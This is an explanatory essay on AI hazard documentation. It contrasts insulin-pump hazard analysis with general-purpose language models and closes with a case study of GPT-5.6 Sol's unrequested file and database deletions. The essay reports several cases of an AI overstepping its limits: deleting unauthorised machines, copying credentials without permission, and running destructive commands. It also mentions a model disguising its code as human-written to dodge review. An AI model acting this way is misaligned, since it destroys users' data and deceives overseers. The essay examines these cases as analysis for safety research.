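# Can a written list of known hazards make a general-purpose AI safe to operate?

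## What hazard documents are and what they are meant to do

Companies that release AI models usually publish documents about what can go wrong with them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, publish a long report with each major model, rules on what customers may do with it, and descriptions of the mistakes it tends to make. Makers of medical pumps, ladders and bleach publish similar documents. A pump is a fixed-function system, meaning it has one stated task. But the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are general-purpose AI, which people can use for a wide range of tasks the developer never specified. The same model may draft a will and later delete files on a company server. It is an open question whether a written list of hazards can help as much with such a model as it does with a pump.

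### Hazard, risk and control

A hazard is a condition or behaviour of a system that can lead to harm. An electric kettle's main hazard is the litre and a half of boiling water inside it. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The boiling water is the same hazard in every house, but the risk of it scalding a toddler is close to zero in a house without children. A control is anything that makes the hazard less likely or less harmful, such as a locking lid, a switch that cuts the power, or a sticker that reads "hot". Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the controls are in place, and it is never zero because someone can still knock over a full kettle.

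The operational design domain is the set of stated conditions and uses within which a system should work safely. For the kettle, it fits in a line or two of the manual: water only, indoors, on a flat surface, filled between the two marks. If someone heats soup in it, they are using it outside that domain, and the manufacturer's safety tests are no longer much evidence that it is safe. A line or two is enough because the kettle does only one thing. For the same reason, hazard analysis (a systematic search for a system's hazards before anyone uses it) is much easier for kettles than for language models.

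### System cards, usage policies and lists of limitations

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, tests, safeguards and known problems. The developer's staff write it, and the most likely readers are researchers, journalists, regulators and the more careful business customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is typical of current system cards. It covers seven areas: catastrophic risks, ability to carry out cyberattacks, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent (running code or using a computer by itself), alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developer intends), the model's own welfare, and general capabilities. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself.

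A usage policy is the developer's rules for what users may do with the system. It governs people's conduct more than the model's, prohibiting some uses and setting extra conditions for sensitive ones. Every customer agrees to it, though presumably few read it. The list of known limitations is usually part of a longer document, such as the system card or technical documentation for programmers. Its shortest version is the line under a chat window that tells users the model can make mistakes.

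The system card descends from the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They wanted every trained model to come with a short document describing its intended uses and how well it performs for different groups of people. Their two worked examples, a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments, were both fixed-function systems.

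OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, of March 2023, applied the idea to a general-purpose model and extended it to the system around the model, including access controls and monitoring for abuse. The twelve entries in its central list are of different kinds. "Hallucinations" (false statements made with confidence) are a behaviour of the model, "cybersecurity" is a field, and "economic impacts" are effects on society. More than 50 experts helped to find the problems. OpenAI chose their fields partly from risks already seen in earlier systems, and conceded that its way of recruiting probably favoured risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms", so the list reflects where a particular group of people looked. OpenAI called the card "not comprehensive" and excluded image inputs, which its *GPTV System Card* later covered, and custom fine-tuning, meaning further training of the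 model on a customer's own data.

Cards have since become much longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, runs to more than 300 pages. Some of its entries are far more concrete than anything in a list of twelve topics. One describes the model trying to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review.

### Why engineers put warnings last

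Safety engineers rank design changes first, protective measures second and warnings last, an order they call the hierarchy of controls. For the kettle, a design change would be a cord too short for a child to reach from the floor. The automatic cut-off is a protective measure, and the sticker is a warning. The short cord protects everyone in the house, including people who are tired or cannot read, and so does the cut-off until it breaks. The sticker works only if someone reads it, understands it and can act on it.

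The ranking applies to AI imperfectly. Denying an agent permission to delete files is clearly a design change. Training a model to refuse certain requests fits that category less well, because training changes how often a model does something but rarely makes it impossible. The classifiers Anthropic added to Claude Fable 5 are a good example of protective measures. They are separate programs that detect requests on dangerous topics, and when the cybersecurity classifier triggers, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic judged these cybersecurity safeguards extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break.

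System cards, usage policies and lists of limitations are by themselves warnings. It is doubtful that even experts read them in full. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, a review by someone who writes one for every major release, reports that the June card is 319 pages long and that the reviewer skipped parts of it. Warnings can be even harder to act on. Someone who knows that a model sometimes invents facts does not know which sentences are invented, and checking every sentence removes much of the point of asking. OpenAI noted in the GPT-4 card that hallucinations can become more dangerous as a model becomes more truthful, because people who keep getting right answers stop checking. A warning about invented facts therefore probably becomes less effective as the model improves.

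### The case for writing hazards down

The best argument for hazard documents is that they help developers apply stronger controls than warnings. They give testers somewhere to start. OpenAI's outside experts began with a guess about which areas were most dangerous, tested those, and adjusted as they went. Hallucination was a known problem in earlier models, so OpenAI measured it and trained against it. On the company's internal tests, the released GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than its predecessor at avoiding false claims about the world, and 29 points higher at not adding things to a text it had to stick to. These are a developer's own tests of a 2023 model, but they show how naming a hazard can help engineers measure it and then reduce it.

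Firms that build products on someone else's model also need these documents, because they cannot inspect the training and have to rely on what the developer publishes. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* makes this argument and adds that, without disclosure, consumers find it harder to understand a model's limits or seek redress for harm.

Publication also lets outsiders hold a developer to its commitments. After Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the model's card section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He agreed that the model fell short of Anthropic's upper threshold for biological weapons. He rejected the company's decision that the model had not crossed a threshold for autonomous research, citing an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that AI was already speeding up research inside Anthropic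 by a factor of about 1.9. He could make that argument only because the threshold was published. He also complained that Anthropic had never made clear what test result would count as crossing the biological threshold. It is hard to show that a developer has broken a commitment that vague.

### How much developers disclose

The most detailed audit is an annual one. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they publish about their flagship models. The average was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average a year earlier had been 58, but the researchers replaced 55 of the indicators and made others stricter, so part of the fall may come from a harder test. The results on risk are more informative than the total:

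| What the company published | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Permitted and prohibited uses | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| The risks it considered | 9 |
| The controls it added in the later stages of training | 8 |
| Which control addresses which risk | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, at the time of release | 4 |
| Evidence on whether the controls work | 3 |
| Enough detail for outsiders to repeat that evaluation | 0 |

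Nine companies publicly described what might go wrong, and three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published evidence that their controls make a difference. A company may have good controls without disclosing them, but an outsider cannot tell whether it does. The index covers the flagship models of May 2025, so it predates the very long cards of 2026.

Results depend a good deal on what the auditors ask. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions drawn from the documentation criteria of the European Union's AI Act, and the mean was higher, at 64 per cent. Apertus 70B, a Swiss model designed with that law in mind, scored highest.

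Many developers also publish a safety framework, a standing policy on how the company will manage catastrophic risks across all its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of these against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. No company reached 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept. Without a stated limit, nobody can say whether the residual risk is too high. The grades measure written commitments, not conduct, so a company's practice could be better or worse than its score suggests.

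AI companies also change their commitments. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that had weakened earlier promises without a clear justification, and Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026) reported on another outside review that had reached a similar conclusion. *Silent Revision* (2026) aims to measure unannounced edits.

### Three ways a list can fail

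A hazard can be missing from the list, or it can be listed without a reliable way to stop it. An entry can also describe a version or setup of the AI that is no longer in use.

Developers report hazards they have not controlled, so examples are easy to find. Anthropic stated in its June card that the new model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and released it. That may have been a reasonable decision, but listing the hazard does not prevent it. Some controls cover only part of a model's use. The same model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors, and Anthropic dealt with this largely by changing the claude.ai system prompt, the instructions its chat site gives the model before each conversation. Businesses that build their own products on the model write their own system prompts, so they don't get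 that fix automatically.

Entries go out of date quickly. Two days after publishing the June card, Anthropic changed how one group of safeguards behaved and rewrote the passages about them. It logged the change publicly, which is good practice, but anyone who had saved the file on release day now had a wrong description. Fable 5.1 followed after twelve weeks, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) came ten weeks after that. An assessment can also go out of date because people learn something new. In the September card, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents during cybersecurity tests. Six of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored had published no protocol for versioning their models, so customers can't be sure which model a given document covers.

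A document can also fail to match the product from the first day. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent without the additional safeguards that the company applies in production. This errs on the side of caution, since customers get more protection, but the figures still describe a different setup from the one customers use.

A hazard can be missing from the published documents whether or not anyone knew about it. Companies have promised little searching for the unknown ones, and most scored near zero on commitments to do so in the audit by Stelling and colleagues. Wan and colleagues point to one motive for leaving out a known hazard, which is that publishing good capability results helps to sell a model while publishing risks may invite lawsuits. The omission can also be innocent, as when one team has seen a problem and the people writing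 the card have not. On the day of release, outsiders can't tell whether a missing hazard was known, and they can find out later only from evidence such as an old test log or an earlier paper. More searching before release can uncover hazards nobody knows about, but it does nothing about a hazard that someone at the company has already found and left out.

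## A drug pump and a language model: hazard analysis for one task and for any task

An insulin pump delivers insulin under the skin of someone with diabetes, in small amounts throughout the day and larger amounts at meals. In *Insulin Pump Software Certification*, Chen, Lawford and colleagues divide a typical pump into a user interface, a controller, a pumping mechanism, a reservoir and a wireless link. If a hazard list can make any complicated machine safe, it should make this one safe, because everyone agrees on what the pump is for and doctors know what insulin does to the body.

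### One hazard, from function to control

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published *A hazard analysis for a generic insulin infusion pump* (Zhang, Jones and Jetley, 2010). They analyzed an abstract design so that the results could serve as a reference for any future pump. They consulted manufacturers, pump users and clinicians, reviewed national and international standards, and read the FDA's adverse event reports, which cover cases where a device may have hurt someone. They called the result "fairly comprehensive" but said it needed more input from the diabetes community. *The Generic Infusion Pump (GIP)*, from the Generic Infusion Pump Research Project, describes a wider effort to identify the hazards, causes and controls common to all infusion pumps, which deliver drugs or nutrients into the body at a set rate.

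The pump delivers insulin at a rate someone has set, so one obvious hazard is an overdose. The analysts then look for causes. Someone may have programmed the wrong rate, possibly because of a fault in the keypad software. Masci's *A preliminary hazard analysis for the GIP number entry software* traces an overdose to software that ignores some keystrokes. If it ignores a decimal point, for example, 1.5 becomes 15. The pump may also read one keystroke as several, a fault called "key bounce". In one of FDA's *Examples of Reported Infusion Pump Problems*, a user enters 10 mL per hour and the pump registers 100. Many of the design errors that Masci identified also apply to other medical devices, such as ventilators.

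Engineers can act on a cause this specific. They can write the keypad software to ignore a second signal that arrives faster than any finger could press. They can add a protective measure, such as the alerts in newer "smart" pumps for settings outside safe limits. They can also use the manual to tell users to check the screen before pressing start, though that is the weakest option. A follow-up to the FDA analysis, *Generic safety requirements for developing safe insulin pump software* (2011), turned the hazards into requirements that manufacturers can check their software against. It left some values open where they depend on the pump or clinical practice.

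The list can be nearly complete because a great many causes lead to only a few outcomes. A pump can deliver too much insulin, too little, or the right amount at the wrong time. It can also push air into the tube, catch fire, or fail in a few other ways. A limit on the dose works whether the extra zero came from a bouncing key, a tired parent or a hacker, so it protects people even from causes that nobody has listed. (It does miss a wrong dose that happens to fall within the limits.)

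The FDA's draft guidance listed 56 potential hazards for infusion pumps of all kinds. The agency wanted manufacturers to address them in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a device is safe enough for its stated use. According to the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for Office of Management and Budget Review* (2014), the FDA expected the write-up to take about two hours per hazard. One commenter thought ten hours was more realistic, even for an experienced team, and manufacturers in an informal survey reported nearly 13 person-months for the whole document. The FDA replied that much of this time went into finding and controlling hazards, which its quality rules required anyway. Even the highest figure is manageable for a company that will sell the pump for years.

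### What the reports added

Manufacturers knew before the 2010 analysis that a pump can give an overdose, but they still sold faulty pumps. FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010) counted about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps from 2005 through 2009, including numerous injuries and deaths. Manufacturers carried out 87 recalls in those five years. Fourteen were Class I, meaning a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, and 70 were Class II, meaning the harm is likely to be temporary or the chance of serious harm is remote.

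US hospitals had more than two million external infusion pumps in 2006, so the reports come to roughly one a year for every 180 hospital pumps. That ratio is only a rough guide, because some of the reports involved pumps used at home and many problems presumably went unreported.

Few of the faults that the FDA described would have surprised a hazard analyst. Some pumps failed to sound an alarm, and others had casings that broke in normal use or batteries that died early. Some screens did not make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. If a nurse enters 154 for a 154-pound patient and the pump treats the number as kilograms, a dose based on weight will be 2.2 times too high. Any analyst's list would have included "wrong dose", but pumps with the confusing screen were still sold.

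The FDA concluded that many of the problems came from design and engineering. For insulin pumps, however, MDedge's *Safety of Insulin Pumps Reviewed* reports that members of an outside FDA advisory panel agreed that user-related issues outweighed technological ones. I would not call this a deep disagreement, because a display that hides the unit causes what looks like a user's mistake. In its final guidance of December 2014, the FDA defined the infusion pump system to include the pump, the patient, the user, the place of use and any connected network.

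Reports made after the pumps were sold mostly added causes. Manufacturers had listed some problems as "unknown", and later analyses traced many of these to design faults that engineers could have corrected before release. Zhang, Jones and Jetley also used the reports to draw up their tables, so their list is nearly complete partly because it drew on reports of harm to earlier patients. Their analysis came almost fifty years after the first reported insulin pump, which Chen and colleagues date to the early 1960s. Researchers have continued to learn from failures since then. In *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2019) built a classification of hazards and applied it to the most serious recalls from 2001 to 2017.

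The FDA received 16,849 reports about insulin pumps between 2006 and 2009, including 310 deaths, and most did not describe what had gone wrong with the pump. The most common entry for the type of problem was "unknown", at 20 per cent. Chen and colleagues note that 41 of the deaths involved blood sugar that was too high or too low, which suggests a pump fault but doesn't prove one.

The list of hazards for an insulin pump grows when the pump gains a function, even though it still only delivers insulin. Wireless links let a pump exchange data with a glucose monitor or a remote computer, but they also give hackers a way to access the pump. Newer "closed-loop" pumps measure blood sugar and set the dose automatically. Chen and colleagues left these out of their analysis because they are much more complex. They also left out the tubing and most of the battery's behaviour to keep the example manageable.

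### Every function and every environment

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain why this approach does not carry over to a language model. A system's hazards depend on what it does and how it does it. A bridge can fall down, a boat can tip over, and a railway can put two trains on the same track. If a system has a specific function, engineers can predict its hazards from that function and the environment where people will use it. A general-purpose model has no specific function, so the analysis has to consider every function someone might ask of it, in every environment where someone might use it.

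It is standard in safety engineering to define hazards in relation to a system's environment. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a guide to hazard analysis for AI, uses the definition from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. She defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss when it coincides with some set of worst-case conditions in the environment. An analyst with no idea of the environment therefore can't say which states are hazards.

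Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of someone who asks a language model to rewrite a piece of text. The person may be improving their own writing in a second language, or may be passing off another student's essay as their own. Testing the model by itself will not reveal the cheating, because the output is identical in both cases and nothing is wrong with it. They add that a general tool gets more demands than any single product built on it, so it should perhaps meet a higher standard of safety, even though that is harder.

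Their argument about hazards doesn't depend on their tentative view that language models fail often because they lack a model of the world, which looks less plausible now than when they wrote. A more capable model fails less often at any given task, but people then give it more tasks, so the list of functions grows as AI improves.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, reaches a similar conclusion using the idea of an operational design domain, which she borrows from self-driving cars. Showing that a car is safe on a highway in clear weather does not show that it is safe in a city or in a storm. General models have no stated domain, and Khlaaf argues that this makes their risk "intractable" to assess because they have so many applications. She contrasts this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against particular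 requirements rather than a generic vehicle for all domains.

AI developers' usage policies usually forbid some uses and allow the rest, including uses that nobody has tested. An operational design domain instead lists the conditions in which a system is designed to operate.

### A rough count

Suppose a developer tried to cover everything. Khlaaf's framework has 17 application domains, such as law, finance and human health, and eight roles for the people around a system, such as the end user and the person whose data went into it. The developer could also list ten tools that an AI agent might have, including e-mail, a web browser, a file store and a payment system.

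An agent can have any combination of the tools, and some hazards require more than one. For example, an agent can leak private files by e-mail only if it can both read the files and send e-mail. Ten tools allow 1,024 combinations, including no tools. The last column uses the FDA's figure of two hours to write up each hazard and assumes one hazard per combination.

| What the analysts cover | Combinations | Hours to write up |
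|---|---|---|
| One domain, one role, one set of tools | 1 | 2 |
| 17 domains and 8 roles, no tools | 136 | 272 |
| The same, with one of 10 tools at a time | 1,360 | 2,720 |
| The same, with any combination of 10 tools | 139,264 | 278,528 |
| The same, with any combination of 20 tools | 142,606,336 | about 285 million |

At 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need about 139 years to analyze the hazards of every combination of ten tools. Each additional tool would double that time.

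The count is crude. It is too low because a domain such as law includes both drafting a will and advising a prisoner, but it also includes many combinations that are harmless or repeat each other. A language model could draft all 139,264 entries fairly cheaply, so labour may not be the main obstacle. Someone would still have to judge whether the entries were right, which takes knowledge of particular hospitals, courts and schools that the developer mostly doesn't have.

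A system can have an enormous number of states and still be possible to analyse. A pump does, if one multiplies every dose setting by every patient, drug and battery level. Engineers don't have to check every state because the most dangerous ones all show up in the flow of fluid, which they can measure and limit. A language model produces text and actions, and there is no single quantity to limit. The most promising replies to Bloomfield, Rushby and Khlaaf are attempts to find a substitute for the flow rate.

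### Listing kinds of harm

A developer can list kinds of harm even if it can't list every case. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 lists twelve broad kinds. Bloomfield and Rushby are fairly optimistic about finding such hazards for products with a specific function. They suggest thinking about how an incompetent or malicious person would behave in the same role. Their example is Tay, a Twitter bot that Microsoft designed to learn from its conversations. Someone with experience of the internet could have foreseen that hostile users would teach it to post racist messages. They did so within a day, and Microsoft shut it down.

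Broad categories are most useful when the danger is in the output itself. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous in almost any setting, so a developer can train one classifier to detect them and run it on every conversation, without knowing anything about the customer's business. This classifier is probably the closest thing a language model has to a dose limit, although, unlike a fixed numerical limit, it can miss things. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that general rules built into a guard cannot provide assurance for a general-purpose model, because the guard would need an accurate picture of the situation to apply them. They are right about the plagiarised essay, but their conclusion seems too pessimistic for the nerve agent, where the guard needs to know very little about the situation.

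Categories are much less useful when the harm depends on the setting. Khlaaf gives the example of an image classifier for skin cancer whose training data poorly represented some groups of patients. The classifier is more likely to miss a cancer on darker skin. In her sample entry, Khlaaf records the trigger, the people affected and the likely effect, and rates the hazard as "probable" in frequency and "critical" in severity.

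The word "bias" on a list would cover both that case and a hiring tool that marks down women, though the two have different causes and different victims. A reader could not work out from the word alone that the clinic needs more photographs of dark skin. Khlaaf's complaint about catalogues of AI harms in general is that they leave out how a harm applies to a particular system, how likely it is, and how to look for it.

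It's also easy to make a list of categories complete by making it vague. A list with a single entry, "the model may cause harm", would leave nothing out. For the pump, "overdose" is broad but still useful because a doctor can give a number for how much insulin is too much, while most entries in a system card have no such number.

### Looking for unsafe actions

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is Leveson's method for finding hazards that a search for broken parts would miss. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent. Then they diagram who or what controls what and go through each command in the diagram. They ask what happens if the command doesn't come when it should, comes when it shouldn't, comes too early or too late, or stops too soon or goes on too long. Finally, they work out how each dangerous case could happen.

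A central command in an insulin pump is "deliver insulin". Suppose a patient programs a mealtime dose and the pump delivers it, but the meal never arrives. The patient's blood sugar falls dangerously low even though the keypad, motor and software all worked correctly. An engineer who looked only for component faults would miss this hazard, but an analyst using STPA would find it by asking when a correct dose becomes unsafe.

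The same questions work for an AI agent, such as one that answers a shop's customer e-mails and can issue refunds, change orders and delete customer records. Deleting an active customer's record is unsafe. Failing to delete a record may also be unsafe if the customer has a legal right to erasure. Deleting a record before a backup has finished could make a small mistake permanent, and stopping halfway could leave orders with no customer attached. Three commands and four questions give twelve cases to examine, regardless of what customers write.

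This brings back much of what made the pump manageable. Analysts can start from a few dangerous actions, and controls on those actions work even when no one has foreseen the cause. If a person has to approve every deletion, the agent can't delete a record by itself, whether it misread an e-mail, followed a hidden instruction in an attachment, or had some aim of its own.

Bloomfield and Rushby cite some evidence that STPA can find previously unrecognised hazards. Jatho and colleagues used it to find such hazards in both a system that monitors prescription drugs and a face recognition system used in criminal justice. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Dobbe likewise argues for looking for hazards in the whole system, including the people and organisations around the model, and for turning each hazard into a constraint on design or operation. But the two systems Jatho and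 colleagues studied each have one job, so their results don't show that STPA can cover a general-purpose model.

The method is hard to apply when a command is general. Many coding agents have access to a terminal, where the command is "run this". This command is one line in the diagram, but it covers almost everything a computer can do. Conversation is even harder to analyze, because the reader is the one who acts on a chatbot's advice, and that advice may concern medicine, money or a marriage. Analysts can add the reader to the diagram, but they can't go through every piece of advice.

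STPA also requires someone who knows the whole diagram, and usually nobody does. The developer can examine whether its monitoring would notice a model that tries to avoid being shut down, which matters for every customer, but only the shop knows that its refund tool has no upper limit. The shop's own analysis won't find a flaw in training. Each may reasonably assume that the other has dealt with the problem.

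### Narrowing the deployment

The most direct remedy is to limit the model to one task. Khlaaf recommends a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a narrow product can remove some hazards of the underlying model. A medical advice system has no need to query its language model about how to make chemical weapons, so its builders should make such queries impossible.

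An assistant that books appointments for a clinic works in one domain, serves one kind of user and has three tools: a calendar, a patient list and text messages. Three tools allow eight combinations, compared with 139,264 for the general agent. Khlaaf would also have the assessors consider how a hazard might arise, which groups of people it could affect and what it could damage. Her six main routes, 19 protected characteristics and seven kinds of asset give 798 cases for one domain and one role. Assessing them all would be tedious but possible. At two hours each, one person could finish in less than a year, and could probably dismiss many cases in minutes.

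A narrow job also makes outputs easier to check. If a model proposes a timetable, ordinary software can test whether it puts two patients in the same slot, regardless of how the model produced it. For a system that decides on loans, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running the same application again with a different race or gender and comparing the answers. They consider this fairly weak evidence by itself, but nobody could do even that much for "bias" in general.

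Restricting an AI to one task helps people list its hazards much more than it helps them trust the controls. OpenAI's Whisper only turns speech into text. Bloomfield and Rushby report that it can add phrases nobody said, and that in medical records this can produce a wrong list of prescribed drugs. Any doctor could have put "wrong drug in the record" on a hazard list, but a hospital still wouldn't know how often the error will happen or in which recordings.

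Khlaaf points out that engineers can measure how often a motor or a battery fails, but the designers of a machine-learning model decide how it learns, not what it learns, so they can't predict its behaviour from the design. Bloomfield and Rushby think statistical testing may be enough where the stakes are modest, provided the tests match real use. They add that typical AI benchmarks do not meet that standard.

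The limits also have to hold. Unlike a drug pump, a clinic's booking assistant can write a will unless something stops it, because it runs on a general model. Instructing it to discuss only appointments is a fairly weak barrier. Removing tools is a much stronger one, since an assistant without access to prescriptions can't change them.

Bloomfield and Rushby would require a self-driving car to detect when it leaves its permitted conditions and disengage, with evidence that the detection is accurate enough. A car can at least check a map, but the clinic would probably need another language model, with errors of its own, to decide whether a conversation has strayed from appointments into medical advice. For example, a patient who writes "My chest hurts, can I come in on Thursday?" is requesting an appointment but may also be having an emergency.

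The designers may draw the limits badly. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, point out that a description of the operating domain depends on people's understanding of how conditions vary and what limits to expect. If nobody at the clinic imagined a patient with chest pain writing to the booking assistant, neither the description nor the tests will cover that case.

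Narrowing a model to one task doesn't help people who use a general chatbot directly, because they choose it for its lack of a fixed job. It also moves much of the safety work to businesses that build on the model, such as clinics, which have fewer engineers than OpenAI. Because a new version of the model can behave differently in the same product, a clinic has to retest its approved assistant each time it adopts an update.

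## GPT-5.6 Sol: a listed hazard that happened anyway

GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's flagship model in the summer of 2026. Programmers could use it through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Before the release, OpenAI published a warning that the model sometimes took destructive actions nobody had asked for. Within days of the release, programmers reported lost files and a wiped database.

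### What OpenAI published before the release

OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* on 26 June 2026. The card was public, but at the US government's request, only a small group of trusted partners could use the model at that stage. In the first of the card's five main points, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 had a greater tendency than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to go beyond what the user intended, including by taking actions the user had not asked for. OpenAI added that absolute rates remained low.

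The full version, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), followed on 9 July and kept the passages on this hazard almost word for word. One passage reports a test of whether a model can finish a coding task without overwriting changes and data that the testers have slipped into its workspace. Terra and Luna are cheaper models in the same family.

| Score (higher is better) | GPT-5.5 | Sol | Terra | Luna |
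|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided overwriting | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Avoided overwriting and finished the task correctly | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

OpenAI described Sol's avoidance score as slightly below GPT-5.5's, which is fair as a comparison of scores. But if the score is the share of tasks in which the model left the data alone, failures rose by about 40 per cent, from 12 to 17 in every hundred tasks. The testers made the tasks difficult on purpose, so these are not failure rates for ordinary work.

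OpenAI had also dropped the extra prompts that told earlier models, both in testing and on release, to be careful about overwriting. For GPT-5.6 it relied on training instead, to let the model work more independently. The card doesn't make clear whether GPT-5.5's score in the table was measured with those prompts, so a reader can't tell how much protection they gave.

OpenAI's older card for GPT-5.3-Codex was more specific about what can go wrong. It explained that a simple instruction like "clean the folder" can mask dangerous commands such as "rm -rf", which deletes a folder and everything in it without moving anything to the Trash. Codex models were also more likely to try something destructive when they came across a user's changes, so OpenAI trained this model alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits.

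The other passage in the GPT-5.6 card is about long coding jobs inside OpenAI. The company graded misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking or disabling monitoring systems. Level 4 is behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan, which OpenAI had not seen from Sol. OpenAI used Sol to replay parts of its staff's earlier sessions, and forecast from this that Sol would take level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. Its monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size.

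OpenAI thought the model pushed too hard to finish tasks and acted as if its instructions allowed anything they didn't explicitly prohibit. The problem could be worse when the system prompt stressed persistence.

The card describes a user who authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software), numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it picked machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killed the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It stopped after the user objected, and acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be gone. In another example, Sol couldn't read some cloud files, so it searched hidden folders for stored login credentials and copied them to another machine without the user's authorisation.

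In its one sentence of advice to customers, OpenAI says it believes it is important for users to supervise GPT-5.6 when it works as a coding agent, particularly on long jobs. The next sentence is about how much the model had sped up OpenAI's own development work.

### What users reported

The best-known complaint came from Matt Shumer, head of the AI company OthersideAI, who wrote that Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, his screenshot showed the agent running "rm -rf". He acknowledged using full-access mode, which lets Codex work directly on the whole computer.

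Bruno Lemos, a developer, lost a production database, the live one behind a working product. 鹭羽 (2026) reports in a Chinese press article, *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac*, that he had asked only for a small set of test data to try out his app locally. Sol did that, ran its tests, and then began cleaning up data without being asked. Lemos's screenshot shows the model's message that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests", which cleared the tables. it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* reports that he was also in full-access mode.

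A third developer, Joey Kudish, lost files from his home directory, which holds his documents and settings. He said a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts for part of a job, had received a wrong or incomplete path and began deleting from there.

These are the users' own accounts, partly supported by screenshots. Сизов (2026), in *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли*, cautions that a few such posts are not statistical proof that the model alone was at fault, because many other things can make an AI system misbehave. The entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), relies on press coverage, so it adds no independent evidence. Its summary is labelled as AI-generated.

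Similar complaints go back at least to March. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), a user reported that files disappeared from the desktop and several project folders while GPT-5.4 was running with full access. Another user said they had told Codex to delete unnecessary files in one project and lost about 700 GB from their laptop's main drive. Nothing in the thread shows that OpenAI has confirmed either case, but if the reports are accurate, the hazard is older than GPT-5.6.

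### What OpenAI confirmed

On 16 July, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, posted the findings of OpenAI's investigation into "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files (reproduced in Willison, 2026). The problem "most commonly occurs" when Codex runs in full-access mode with both its sandbox and its automatic reviewer turned off. The sandbox keeps the agent's commands inside permitted folders, and the reviewer checks risky actions before they run. In these cases, the model tries to change a setting called $HOME and deletes the real home directory, which Sottiaux called "an honest mistake".

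On a Mac or Linux machine, $HOME holds the location of the user's home directory. A programmer who wants to run a test without disturbing their own settings can point $HOME at a temporary folder and delete that folder afterward. If the change fails, or has lapsed by the time the clean-up command runs, the command deletes the real home directory.

OpenAI's explanation fits Shumer's account well. It fits Kudish's less closely, since he blamed a bad path, and it hardly fits Lemos's, because his loss came from tests that emptied a database. OpenAI has confirmed that Sol deleted some users' files and has described one way it happened, but that doesn't explain every complaint. Sottiaux's "most commonly" allows for other causes, but Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* changed the phrase to "almost always".

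In a statement partly quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*, Sottiaux wrote that OpenAI did not want the system to delete files accidentally, even in full-access mode. He said such incidents happened "extremely rarely" and promised a detailed post-mortem. He said OpenAI would update the developer message (standing instructions the model receives before the user's request), steer more people towards safer permission modes, and add safeguards to the software that runs the model's commands.

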